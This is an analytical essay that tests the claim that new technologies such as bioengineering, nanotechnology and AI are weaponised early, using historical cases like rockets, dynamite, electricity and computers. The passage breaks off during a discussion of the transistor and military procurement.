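# Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI as potential weapons in a world of scarce resources

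## The argument that new technologies become weapons first

Writers on war and on catastrophic risk (the risk of global harm, up to human extinction) have often remarked that people turn powerful inventions into weapons. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who spent decades working to keep biology out of war, made this point in *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001), a talk he gave in August 2000 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings on arms control that scientists have held since 1957. He said that people had intensively exploited every major technology for hostile as well as peaceful purposes, naming metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy, and asked whether the same must happen with biotechnology.

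In a prize-winning 1989 article, the naval commander Steven Rose assumed that biotechnology would be used as a weapon. Meselson left the question open. Armies had seldom used disease or poison since the First World War, although many could have, but he thought biotechnology might change that.

Other writers treat the pattern as a forecast. Fitted together, their claims make an argument with four premises:

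1. People have turned nearly every major new technology to war.
2. A technology is most dangerous in its early phase, the years between its first working version and the spread of defences, rules and rival versions.
3. Scarcity, meaning demand for a resource such as oil, water or computer chips that exceeds supply at the accustomed price, gives states reasons to fight.
4. Bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) could do more damage than earlier technologies, or put great damage within reach of more people.

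The conclusion is that the early uses of these three technologies are likely to be destructive unless someone acts to prevent this. The premises come from different people, who disagree about the remedy, and none of them states the whole argument in this form.

### The three technologies

Bioengineering means deliberately altering living things, usually by changing their DNA, or making biological molecules to order. Many writers call it biotechnology. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) dates the field from 1972, when biochemists first built a new DNA molecule in a controlled way. The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 are a familiar product of bioengineering.

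Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The US National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) lists sunscreen, paint and stain-resistant trousers among the goods that already contained nanoparticles. Molecular manufacturing is a far more ambitious proposal in which machines would build products, including more factories, by placing molecules precisely. Nobody has achieved it, but most of the alarm about nanotechnology as a weapon concerns this proposal rather than existing products.

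AI is software that performs tasks which would otherwise take human judgement, such as recognising a face or drafting a letter. Most present systems, including phone chatbots, learn to do this by training on very large amounts of data. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because it keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. For this reason, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, objects to calling AI development an arms race. It argues that although AI has military applications, the term treats a broad source of economic growth as a zero-sum contest between states.

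### Who holds which premise

The economist Tyler Cowen states the premise about past technologies in its most general form. His column *What If Our Technology Turns Against Us?*, written when a Russian invasion of Ukraine was still only a possibility, calls it a "general principle of world history" that new technologies eventually become weapons or instruments of warfare. His examples are the horse, the railroad, the airplane and nuclear power. The phrase "instruments of warfare" is broad, since it covers a railway that carries troops as well as a bomb. Cowen also thinks that AI in human hands could cause military conflict well before it matches the machines of science fiction. He writes that "40% of Skynet will be plenty dangerous", referring to the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films.

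In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, both rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale activity. He argued that the newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Their products could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Needing only knowledge increases the number of people who could do harm, and self-copying increases the harm each could do. Joy called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

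John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear reactor in every house and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Their comparison is a good reason to distrust Joy's dates. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years, and it has not happened. The comparison is a weaker objection to the mechanism he described, which does not depend on when the technology arrives.

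A more consequential disagreement is over who would be most likely to use such weapons. Meselson agreed that biotechnology could put mass destruction in a "multitude of hands", but he expected the outcome to depend less on lone misanthropes, cults or minor states than on the policies of the major powers. He also denied that biological weapons were easy to make, pointing out that the American wartime programme employed roughly 3,400 people. The astronomer Martin Rees, founder of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, sides with Joy. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) wrote that millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology, and that regulating them all would be no more effective than drug laws are. Agreements among a few governments could remove most of the danger if Meselson is right, but would leave the worst of it untouched if Rees is.

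None of the four Rees texts discussed here presents shortage as a reason for states to go to war, though he mentions resources more often than the other writers and readers can easily take him to hold the premise about scarcity. In his 2014 lecture, *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, he expected setbacks this century because a larger and more demanding population strains ecosystems and, "most important of all", because new technology creates new vulnerabilities. In an Undark interview, *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he listed ecological stress and the misuse of technology as separate concerns. In a later lecture under the same title as the first, Rees (2017) treated shortage as a reason to develop technology quickly, urging scientists to be "evangelists for new technologies" because the world cannot otherwise supply enough food and sustainable energy. His preface to *The Era of Global Risk*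 (2023), which Beard, Rees and colleagues edited, makes the same point.

Rees comes closest to describing violence motivated by scarce resources. His worst nightmare, he says, is an "eco-fanatic" with laboratory skills who believes that the planet has a few billion people too many. But this is one person acting on an ideology, while the premise concerns governments competing for supplies. Joy's argument does not depend on scarcity either. He feared an arms race in the new technologies, perhaps above everything else, and he attributed the drive to develop them to habits, desires, the economic system and a "competitive need to know". The scarcity premise therefore has the weakest support among the writers who supply the other three, and someone who rejects it can still accept those.

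The premise about the early phase has a precedent in military writing. According to a 2010 NATO paper quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, the most destructive periods of history tend to come when means of attack gain the advantage over defence. This claim concerns the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, and it supports the premise only if new weapons usually favour the attacker at first. Joy thought his three technologies would, and expected no adequate shield against them in time. Mark Gubrud made a similar forecast about nanotechnology in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute. The historian Niall Ferguson makes a current version of the argument, based on the lack of rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled AI races,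 one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. In June 2026 he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

Joy, Meselson and Cowen share a premise but disagree about what to do. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and Meselson wanted governments to ban biological and chemical weapons completely and to verify the ban. Cowen opposes stopping, arguing that China and Russia have no plans to stop and that the United States must try to stay ahead. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he repeated that rivals would not slow down. But in its closing passage, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI might itself become "the bad guy". He had his own government in mind and gave the Vietnam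 War as the precedent. The "deliberate steps" in the argument's conclusion could therefore mean a treaty, a halt to research, a faster national programme or a check on the country that wins.

### Dual use, and two versions of the historical claim

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Export-control officials commonly use it to mean "civilian and military". Others include any harmful use, whether by armies, criminals or terrorists. This wider meaning suits the argument better because Joy and Rees worry about misuse by individuals.

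If "dual use" covers everything that people could use for good or ill, it includes kitchen knives. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) suggests a stricter test, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. NATO (2020), by contrast, calls human technology "virtually always" dual-use, from hunting tools to satellites. On that reading, calling AI dual-use gives no information about how dangerous it is.

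The same looseness affects the history. Two claims need separating:

- The weak claim: people sooner or later exploit nearly every major technology for war.
- The strong claim: people put new technologies to military use before civilian use.

Cowen's "eventually" makes his principle a weak claim. Meselson's observation is also weak, and he later softened it, changing "every" to "virtually every major technology" in *Bioterror* (Meselson, 2002). The National Academies' report likewise asserts only that people have used each major new technology for hostile purposes, not that they did so first. None of these writers makes the strong claim that new technologies become weapons first, and Joy's account conflicts with it. He wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were being developed almost exclusively by corporations, for commercial ends, whereas nuclear, biological and chemical technologies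 came out of government laboratories.

Even that contrast depends on the starting point. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), weapons of mass destruction grew out of research that scientists intended for peaceful purposes. Joy calls the same technologies largely military. Both descriptions can be true, because one is about the underlying science and the other about the engineering. Robert Koch described the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium in 1876, in work that founded modern bacteriology, and the Japanese army made its crude anthrax bombs more than half a century later. Medical use came first if the technology is bacteriology, but military use came first if it is the production of anthrax for dispersal. Testing the strong claim therefore requires choosing a starting point before counting cases.

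The conclusion about early uses depends on the gap between the first hostile use and the first adequate protection, so it needs a claim between the weak and strong ones. The weak claim is not enough, because a hostile use eighty years after the invention falls outside the early phase and may meet defences and treaties. The strong claim is more than the argument requires. Civilians could use a technology a decade before armies did, and the premise about the early phase would still apply if armies followed before defences and rules had spread.

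Nuclear weapons fit the idea of a dangerous early phase only in part. As Joy recounts, the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and destroyed two cities within a month. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in June 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. The only wartime uses therefore came before any rival had the bomb. But Rees, in the 2014 lecture, puts the greatest danger in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides had nuclear arsenals and President Kennedy reportedly estimated the odds of disaster as "between one in three and evens". Whether the early phase was the most dangerous depends on whether danger is judged by the actual use of the weapons or by the risk of nuclear war.

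### Why four kinds of evidence are needed

Military funding of a technology is very weak evidence that it will kill anyone. Military funding, military use, destructive use and catastrophe can each occur without the others.

Military funding can have a largely civilian result, as when Joy worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, putting a version of the Unix operating system on the internet. *Militarised technology*, an essay on how military money shapes research, argues that such funding makes a technology more likely, but not certain, to be mainly useful to armed forces. Funding can also produce weapons that are never used, as in the American biological programme that Meselson described, whose stocks the government destroyed after renouncing such weapons in 1969. Budgets are therefore evidence of interest and expectation, but showing use requires separate evidence.

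Many military uses of technology are not destructive. Armies use weather forecasts, vaccines and payroll software, and, as the NATO article notes, commanders can use technology to limit harm to their own side as well as to inflict it on the enemy. Armies will always have adopted more technologies than they have killed with, and Cowen's principle, which refers to "instruments of warfare", is about all the technologies they adopt.

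A small group can use biology as a weapon. In 1984, members of a religious cult spread *Salmonella* on salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, apparently to test a plan for keeping voters away from a local election. About 750 people became ill, and nobody died. Meselson's account of the episode gives only limited support to Joy's worry about small groups, because the attackers used a common bacterium, not an engineered one, and the harm stayed within one community.

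Catastrophe is the rarest of the four and the hardest to infer from the others. Beard and colleagues describe a global catastrophic risk as one that involves, for example, a sudden disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control, or the failure of critical global systems. All six technologies on Meselson's list were used in war without ending civilisation, though nuclear energy may have come close. The historical record therefore makes hostile use look nearly certain but gives no comparable support to a forecast of collapse or extinction. Such a forecast has to rest on what is new about the three technologies.

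Suppose, for illustration, that armed forces are certain to fund a technology, and that the chances that they then use it, that the use is destructive, and that the destruction grows into a catastrophe are one half at each step. The chance of catastrophe by this route is one in eight. Assuming that funding leads inevitably to catastrophe would overstate the risk eightfold, and the error grows quickly if the chance of the last step is below one half, as the record so far suggests.

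New technologies could also cause a catastrophe without being used as weapons. Joy's best-known fear, that self-copying machines might reduce the living world to "gray goo", begins with a laboratory accident. Rees describes experiments in 2012 that made an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible, and the American government's later moratorium on funding such work. The concern was partly that the research would help terrorists and partly that a laboratory with poor containment might release a virus by mistake. A pandemic that began by mistake would not be evidence that new technologies become weapons.

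## What the historical record shows about military and civilian use

The dates in the table below can test the strong claim that military use of a new technology comes before civilian use. The count starts from the first version that worked. A civilian use counts if people outside a laboratory paid for the technology, relied on it or did serious work with it. A military use counts if armed forces used the technology in a war or an operation, which excludes trials, purchases and research grants.

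| Technology | First working version | First notable civilian use | First notable military use | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | China, 9th century | Fireworks, by the 12th century; blasting in mines, 1627 | Fire weapons in Chinese sieges, 10th century | Military |
| Steam railways | Locomotive, 1804 | Stockton and Darlington line, 1825 | Prussian corps sent to Kraków, 1846 | Civilian |
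| Nitroglycerin and dynamite | 1847 and 1867 | Rock blasting, mid-1860s | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | Civilian |
| Electric power | Dynamo, 1866–71 | Factory and street lighting, 1870s | Searchlights in the siege of Paris, 1870–71 | Disputed |
| Radio | 1895–96 | Newspaper reports of a regatta, 1898 | South African War, 1899–1900 | Civilian, narrowly |
| Aeroplanes | 1903 | Air mail, February 1911 | Italian flights over Libya, October 1911 | Disputed |
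| Liquid-fuel rockets | 1926 | Upper-atmosphere research, 1946; satellite, 1957 | V-2 attacks, September 1944 | Military |
| Nuclear fission | Discovery, 1938; reactor, 1942 | Medical isotopes, 1946; power station, 1954 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Military |
| Electronic computers | 1942–45 | Census and office work, 1951 | Codebreaking, 1944 | Military |
| Internet | ARPANET, 1969 | Computer sharing between universities, early 1970s | Separate military network, 1983 | Civilian |

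Military use has not consistently come before civilian use. Armed forces were the first to use gunpowder, liquid-fuel rockets, fission and computers, while civilians were the first to use railways, dynamite, radio and the internet. For electric power and aeroplanes, the answer depends on the definition used.

Armed forces adopted new technologies quickly even when civilians used them first. They took up all nine of the modern technologies within about twenty years, counting railways from the first public steam railway and dynamite from Nobel's patent. The forecast that early uses will be destructive requires only this quick uptake, regardless of who goes first. But a first use can be trivial, such as a few searchlights, and the table doesn't show how much difference each one made.

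### Where the dates are uncertain

Chinese alchemists in the ninth century mixed saltpetre, sulphur and carbon while looking for medicines. An account of a siege in 904 mentions "flying fire", which some historians interpret as gunpowder and others as an ordinary incendiary. The oldest surviving recipes for gunpowder weapons are in a military manual from 1044. Firm evidence of fireworks is later, but sieges were more likely to be recorded than village entertainments.

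The table starts with the liquid-fuel rocket that Robert Goddard flew in Massachusetts in 1926, because the large missiles and space launchers of the next decades used that kind of engine. Powder rockets date from the thirteenth century, though scholars disagree about whether the "flying fire-lances" of 1232 were true rockets.

Whether soldiers or civilians used electricity first depends on which technology is taken as the starting point. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe 2023) dates the dynamo to 1866, when the principle of the self-magnetising generator was discovered, while an earlier draft (Ding and Dafoe 2021) dates it to 1871, when factories could buy a working machine. On either date, the French searchlights at Paris came before most civilian lighting by dynamo. The order is reversed for the electric telegraph, which British railway companies were using by about 1840 and armies first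 relied on in the Crimean War of the 1850s.

British forces took Guglielmo Marconi's radio sets to the war in South Africa in 1899, though the sets worked poorly on land. Ding and Dafoe date the first wartime use of radio a few years too late, to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russians often credit the invention to Alexander Popov, who taught at a naval school, and if they are right, the navy had ties to radio from the beginning.

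Whether civilian or military use of aeroplanes came first depends on which uses count as notable. A pilot carried official mail in India eight months before Italian airmen scouted and bombed in Libya. But the first scheduled passenger airline opened in 1914, after the Libyan flights, so military use came first if civil aviation means carrying passengers. Many people outside North America also credit the first aeroplane flight to the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in Paris in 1906, rather than to the Wright brothers.

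The first electronic computer might be the machine John Atanasoff built at Iowa State College to solve equations, the British codebreaking machine Colossus, or the American ENIAC. Atanasoff's machine had a civilian purpose but never went into regular service. Historians date nuclear power from either a small Soviet station of 1954 or Britain's much larger Calder Hall of 1956. Whichever computer and power station are counted as first, military use came before civilian use.

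### Three patterns

The argument depends more on who did the early development than on who was ahead by a year or two. Weapons projects turned fission and electronic computing into working technologies. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in a civilian laboratory in Berlin, but the American bomb programme built the first reactor. Civil nuclear power then borrowed from military designs, and Calder Hall produced both electricity and plutonium for British bombs. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and the machine's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

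Radio and aeroplanes were civilian inventions that armies adopted within a few years, and gunpowder loosely fits the same pattern. Inventors often approached the armed forces themselves, as the Wrights did in 1905, and early military purchases helped to shape the aircraft industry.

Steam power and railways served civilians for decades before they changed warfare. Ding and Dafoe note in their draft that steam engines at first only pumped water out of flooded mines, and became a general source of power for factories, railways and warships only in the early nineteenth century. Prussia moved some 12,000 men by rail in 1846, but the first war in which railways carried whole armies was the Italian war of 1859, more than thirty years after the Stockton and Darlington line opened.

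The internet fits none of these patterns well. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its predecessor, the ARPANET, and university researchers were the main users. Its managers said they wanted to let researchers share scarce computers, although a popular story holds that the agency wanted a network that would survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, did study that problem. When military sites moved to their own network in 1983, the civilian part kept operating.

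### The German rocket society

Rockets show how hard it can be to separate military from civilian use. In June 1927 a few enthusiasts founded the Society for Space Travel in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland). Hermann Oberth's 1923 book had convinced them that a rocket could leave the atmosphere. Dynomight's blog post *Maybe there's a pattern here?* describes a club that grew to several hundred members, advised Fritz Lang on his film *The Woman in the Moon* and paid for its experiments with dues and small donations. In 1930 it took over a disused ammunition dump on the edge of Berlin. Its early rockets rose about eighteen metres, and a later series rose more than a kilometre.

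The army was interested in rockets before the society had flown any. Dornberger (1963), who ran the army's rocket programme, dates its first research to the autumn of 1929 in his memoir *The German V-2*. By 1932 the society was short of money, and in June some members launched a rocket for the army at its Kummersdorf proving ground, but it failed. According to dynomight, the army offered a contract anyway and the society turned it down after a fierce debate. In other accounts, Rudolf Nebel, who ran the Berlin site, concealed the whole arrangement from the society's board. In both versions, the army decided it would rather hire the society's talent than fund the society.

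The German army's first recruit to its rocket program was Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old student. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld explains that officers arranged for von Braun to write a secret physics dissertation on liquid-fuel rockets. The army's team at Kummersdorf began with four men. Just before Christmas 1932, they tried to light their first engine with a torch on a long stick, and the explosion wrecked the test stand.

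Debts, quarrels and an unpaid water bill had nearly ended the society when the Nazi government cracked down on independent associations, and it dissolved early in 1934. Dynomight also describes the society losing members and money before the Gestapo shut it down. Many members followed von Braun. Johannes Winkler, a founder, worked on engines for military aircraft during the war. Willy Ley, the vice-president, fled to the United States and wrote popular books about space.

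For years the army had no clear weapon in mind. According to Dornberger, his chief told him in January 1936 that more money would depend on proof of military value, and that March Dornberger specified a missile. It was to carry a hundred times the explosive of the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918, travel twice as far, and fit through a railway tunnel. It needed more than sixteen times the thrust of his best engine. The new station at Peenemünde on the Baltic opened in 1937 with about 300 people and employed about 17,000 in 1943.

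The V-2 missile struck London, Antwerp and other cities from September 1944, killing about 5,000 people. At least 10,000 prisoners died because of the programme, many of them in the tunnels where the SS, the Nazi party's armed organisation, forced them to assemble the missiles. Neufeld calls the V-2 a failure as a weapon, an extremely expensive way to drop a ton of explosive on a city, but credits it with bringing forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as ten years. Rockets became a threat to the whole world only after engineers had added nuclear warheads, larger engines and better guidance.

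John Lienhard, who writes on invention at the University of Houston, concludes that the V-2 grew out of the dreams of people who wanted to reach the moon, not out of military vision. Dornberger insists that no company or civilian government would have spent such sums on something with no prospect of profit, and that the rocket "had to find its way into modern technology" as a carrier of explosives. They are describing different stages, since enthusiasts supplied the idea and several of the first engineers, and the army did nearly all the development. Dornberger is less reliable on why the army cared. He says it wanted a weapon the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid, but Neufeld dismisses this explanation as a myth in the National WWII Museum interview.

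### Dynamite, and the hope that weapons would end war

The Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero made nitroglycerin in 1847 and judged it too volatile to use as an explosive. He swallowed some, reported a violent headache and turned to its possible medical uses. Doctors later prescribed it for heart disease. In 1863 Alfred Nobel found that a small charge of gunpowder inside the liquid would set it off reliably, and he began selling it for mines and tunnels. Fatal accidents followed in several countries. In 1867 Nobel mixed it with a porous earth to make dynamite, which was slightly weaker but far safer, and by 1874 he had companies in more than ten countries.

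Both sides used dynamite in the Franco-Prussian War, only three years after the patent. But the great majority went into mining and construction, as dynomight points out, and Nobel did not make his fortune from weapons. Dynamite's military use was limited because it shatters what surrounds it and would burst a gun barrel, so soldiers used it mainly for demolition. Nitroglycerin became a major military material only when chemists turned it into a slower-burning propellant, in Nobel's ballistite of 1887 and the British cordite of 1889. (Dynomight calls Nobel a co-inventor of cordite, but he sued over it and lost.) Nitroglycerin therefore belongs with radio and aeroplanes if judged by its first use in battle, but with railways if judged by its main effect on war, which came forty years after Sobrero's experiment.

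Individuals also used dynamite as a weapon. Irish republicans bombed British cities with it in the early 1880s, and in 1886 someone threw a dynamite bomb at police in Haymarket Square, Chicago. These attacks are an early precedent for Joy's worry about weapons that need no army, although none killed nearly as many people as a single battle.

Nobel thought dynamite was too weak to prevent war. In 1876 he told Bertha von Suttner, who later won the peace prize he founded, that he wanted to invent something so destructive that war would become impossible. He later decided that explosives could never do this because they reached only the troops at the front, and suggested that bacteria might.

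Other inventors had similar hopes. Richard Gatling recalled in 1877 that he had conceived his rapid-firing gun in 1861 as a way for one man to do the fighting of a hundred. He reasoned that armies would shrink and fewer men would face battle and disease. Santos-Dumont suggested during the First World War that a fleet of large aeroplanes could keep European powers away from the Americas. After the war he asked the League of Nations to ban aircraft as weapons. According to Dornberger, even Hitler said in 1943 that there would have been no war if Germany had had the V-2 in 1939.

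Gatling expected more efficient killing to shrink armies, but states used the extra firepower to equip larger ones. Nobel expected fear to stop governments from fighting, but in 1914 they evidently did not fear explosives enough. People still dispute whether nuclear weapons have since proved him right. These hopes gave inventors a reason to keep working on weapons whose effects troubled them.

### Electricity's long road into war

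Electricity is the best-documented case of a slow military effect. Ding and Dafoe study it as a general-purpose technology, which must have many kinds of use as well as many users. The screw doesn't qualify because every industry uses it only to fasten things. Most of the benefit of such a technology also depends on changes in other technologies. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came when they redesigned the plant so that each machine had its own motor.

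All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe leave out aircraft engines, which have few kinds of use, although some scholars would count aviation as general-purpose.

Ding and Dafoe use these properties to predict that a general-purpose technology will affect armed forces broadly, slowly and partly through industry. Observers of early electricity instead expected powerful new weapons. Magazines forecast destructive rays and currents that would explode enemy ammunition, and Gatling imagined an electrical machine that would bring peace by killing whole armies. Armed forces actually got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns. Even Bradley Fiske, the officer who did the most to promote electricity in the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

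Militaries took decades to put some new technologies into full use. The British navy introduced electric gun-firing in the early 1870s, and by 1914 about half its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets in 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. Some of the delay was social. The American navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do it properly, partly because captains disliked receiving orders at sea.

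Much of electricity's effect on military power came through industry. According to Ding and Dafoe, electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, and electrified factories could mass-produce weapons. Armed forces also had to compete with civilian employers for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army gave up its own direct-current systems in coastal forts because the civilian industry had settled on alternating current.

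To test whether civilian industry was decisive, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian armed forces took electricity seriously. Their electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 they jammed Japanese radio. They also trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans intercepted unencrypted Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

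General backwardness might explain that defeat just as well, so the two authors look at submarines, a narrow technology of the same period. Russia did much better with submarines, with 18 modern boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. The comparison helps, but it is imperfect because the submarines ran on electric motors under water, and the authors concede that Russia depended on Germany for their engines, which became a serious weakness when war broke out.

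I would be cautious about the delay as well. Ding and Dafoe count the transformation as complete when a technology has spread across a wide range of military applications, so a technology with hundreds of applications will take a long time almost by definition. It can still cause great harm in one of them early on. On this evidence, a quick first use is compatible with a slow overall effect, and the strong claim conflates the two. Reasoning from electricity's timetable, Ding and Dafoe suggested in a 2021 draft that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They cautioned that they had only one case, that AI systems can act with some autonomy, and that the adoption of new technologies may be speeding up.

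### Ten thousand years of weapons

Case studies may not be representative. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) instead did a statistical analysis of 373 past societies in 35 regions, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, using a world history databank called Seshat. For each society, they recorded the presence or absence of 46 military technologies, such as particular metals, projectiles, kinds of armour and fortifications, and combined these records into a single score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted a region's score in the next.

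The best predictor by far was the score a century earlier, since societies mostly keep the weapons they have. The other effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. A region one standard deviation higher on the combined measure of iron-working and mounted warfare had a score 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. The figure was 0.039 for world population, 0.037 for sharing a language family or similar cultural ties with well-armed societies, and 0.027 for closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Eurasia. Farm productivity had the smallest effect, at 0.020, and it did not hold up in every check. Each figure is the gain from a single century, and even small gains accumulate when the previous level carries over.

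The full model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in scores, but much of that reflects scores persisting from one period to the next. Without the terms for past levels and cultural ties, world population, trade connections, iron and cavalry, and farming still accounted for 72 per cent.

Neither the size of a society nor the sophistication of its government made a detectable difference to its military technology, though Turchin and colleagues had expected both to matter. They give the example of Arabia, which was still a region of small societies when it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade brought it into closer contact with Rome and Persia. Their explanation is that an effective weapon puts neighbours under pressure to copy it or find a counter. If so, weapons spread through contact and rivalry, and a state need not be large to adopt them.

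This is good evidence for the weak claim's mechanism but no evidence about the strong claim. The study tracks how widely societies used military technologies, but it does not separate invention from adoption or date any civilian use. The two technologies that mattered most also had important peaceful uses, since farmers cleared forests with iron axes and horses carried goods. The causal reading also needs some caution because world population has one value for the entire planet at each date, so the model cannot easily separate its effect from that of anything else that was rising everywhere. The study lists resource scarcity among the possible drivers not yet tested.

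### Which technologies get onto the list

Turchin and colleagues chose military technology partly because war leaves abundant traces, such as swords in graves, which outlast wooden ploughs. Writers who list examples from memory have a similar problem, because a discussion of war brings to mind the inventions that mattered in war. Cowen lists the horse, railroad, airplane and nuclear power, and dynomight lists guns, rockets and explosives. Such lists tend to leave out inventions like the piano, the dishwasher and the contraceptive pill.

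Selective recall can greatly exaggerate how often armies use new inventions. Suppose armies made serious use of 60 out of 200 inventions, and a writer recalls 30 per cent of those 60 but only 5 per cent of the other 140. The list would contain 18 military technologies and 7 others, so 72 per cent of the examples would be military, compared with 30 per cent of all 200 inventions.

Military historians, by contrast, notice the tank and the aircraft carrier but overlook technologies that make small improvements to many things. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 military innovations, compiled from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. Leaving out such technologies makes military change look faster and more like the invention of a weapon than it often is.

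The ten technologies in the table, like Cowen's four, are all famous and all had military uses, so they cannot test the weak claim. They can still test the order of use. Early, dramatic military uses are memorable, so the selection probably favours the strong claim, yet that claim still fails. A better test would start from a list compiled with no thought of war, such as a general history of invention, and look up the dates of first military and civilian use for every entry. It would also define "major" and "military use" in advance, so that nobody could exclude the piano as minor or count farming as military because it feeds soldiers.

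Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding military firsts. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, and for thirty years histories of computing called ENIAC the first electronic computer. Other military firsts may still be missing from the record, most probably among recent technologies.

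## Why armed forces pay for technologies before they are commercially useful

Armed forces paid for most of the early development of large rockets, nuclear reactors and electronic computers, partly for economic reasons. Few civilians want the first versions of a new technology, which are usually expensive and unreliable. An army may still buy them if they do something no older device can, because it cares more about performance than price. Its orders give manufacturers practice, which lowers costs, and eventually the price falls far enough to attract civilian buyers.

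The best-known account of this process comes from Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006), a lecture based on his book of the same name, argues that American military research and purchasing sped up the commercial development of aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. Ruttan thought purchasing mattered most because it drove new technologies rapidly down their learning curves.

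### The learning curve

A learning curve relates the cost of making something to the number already made. In its most common form, Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. The cost of the nth unit is C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b is about 0.32 if the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling.

Suppose the first unit of a device costs $100 to make and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent. The second unit then costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 74th about $25. If civilians will pay no more than $25, making all 74 costs about $2,650 but brings in only $1,850, so somebody has to cover the remaining $800. A company might accept that loss in the hope of later profits, but rivals could copy what it learned without sharing the expense. An army that needs the device now can pay the difference without expecting any profit.

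The result depends heavily on the rate of learning. If the cost falls by 30 per cent per doubling, it reaches $25 at about the 15th unit, but at 10 per cent it takes more than 9,000 units. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts the fall for early semiconductors at 20 to 30 per cent. The gap the army has to cover also shrinks if some civilians would pay more. At $50, they could start buying at the ninth unit, leaving a gap of only about $135.

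When a product's cost falls as output rises, practice may have lowered the cost, or lower prices may have brought in more buyers. American orders in the Second World War help to separate the two effects, because battlefield needs largely determined how much the government bought. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on more than 500 American military products from the war, along with monthly records of the labour that went into ships, aircraft and vehicles. Output of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

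Across all the data, about half of the fall in cost came from accumulated experience and half from improvements over time that did not depend on output, though the split varied widely between products. Large orders therefore lower costs, but by less than a simple learning curve implies. The data cover goods that factories already knew how to make, so they are weaker evidence about a technology in its first years.

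### Transistors and integrated circuits

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first transistor in December 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for telephone lines. Its managers feared that the armed services would classify the device. According to PBS, they demonstrated it to military officers in June 1948, a week before announcing it to the press, and deliberately did not ask permission to publish.

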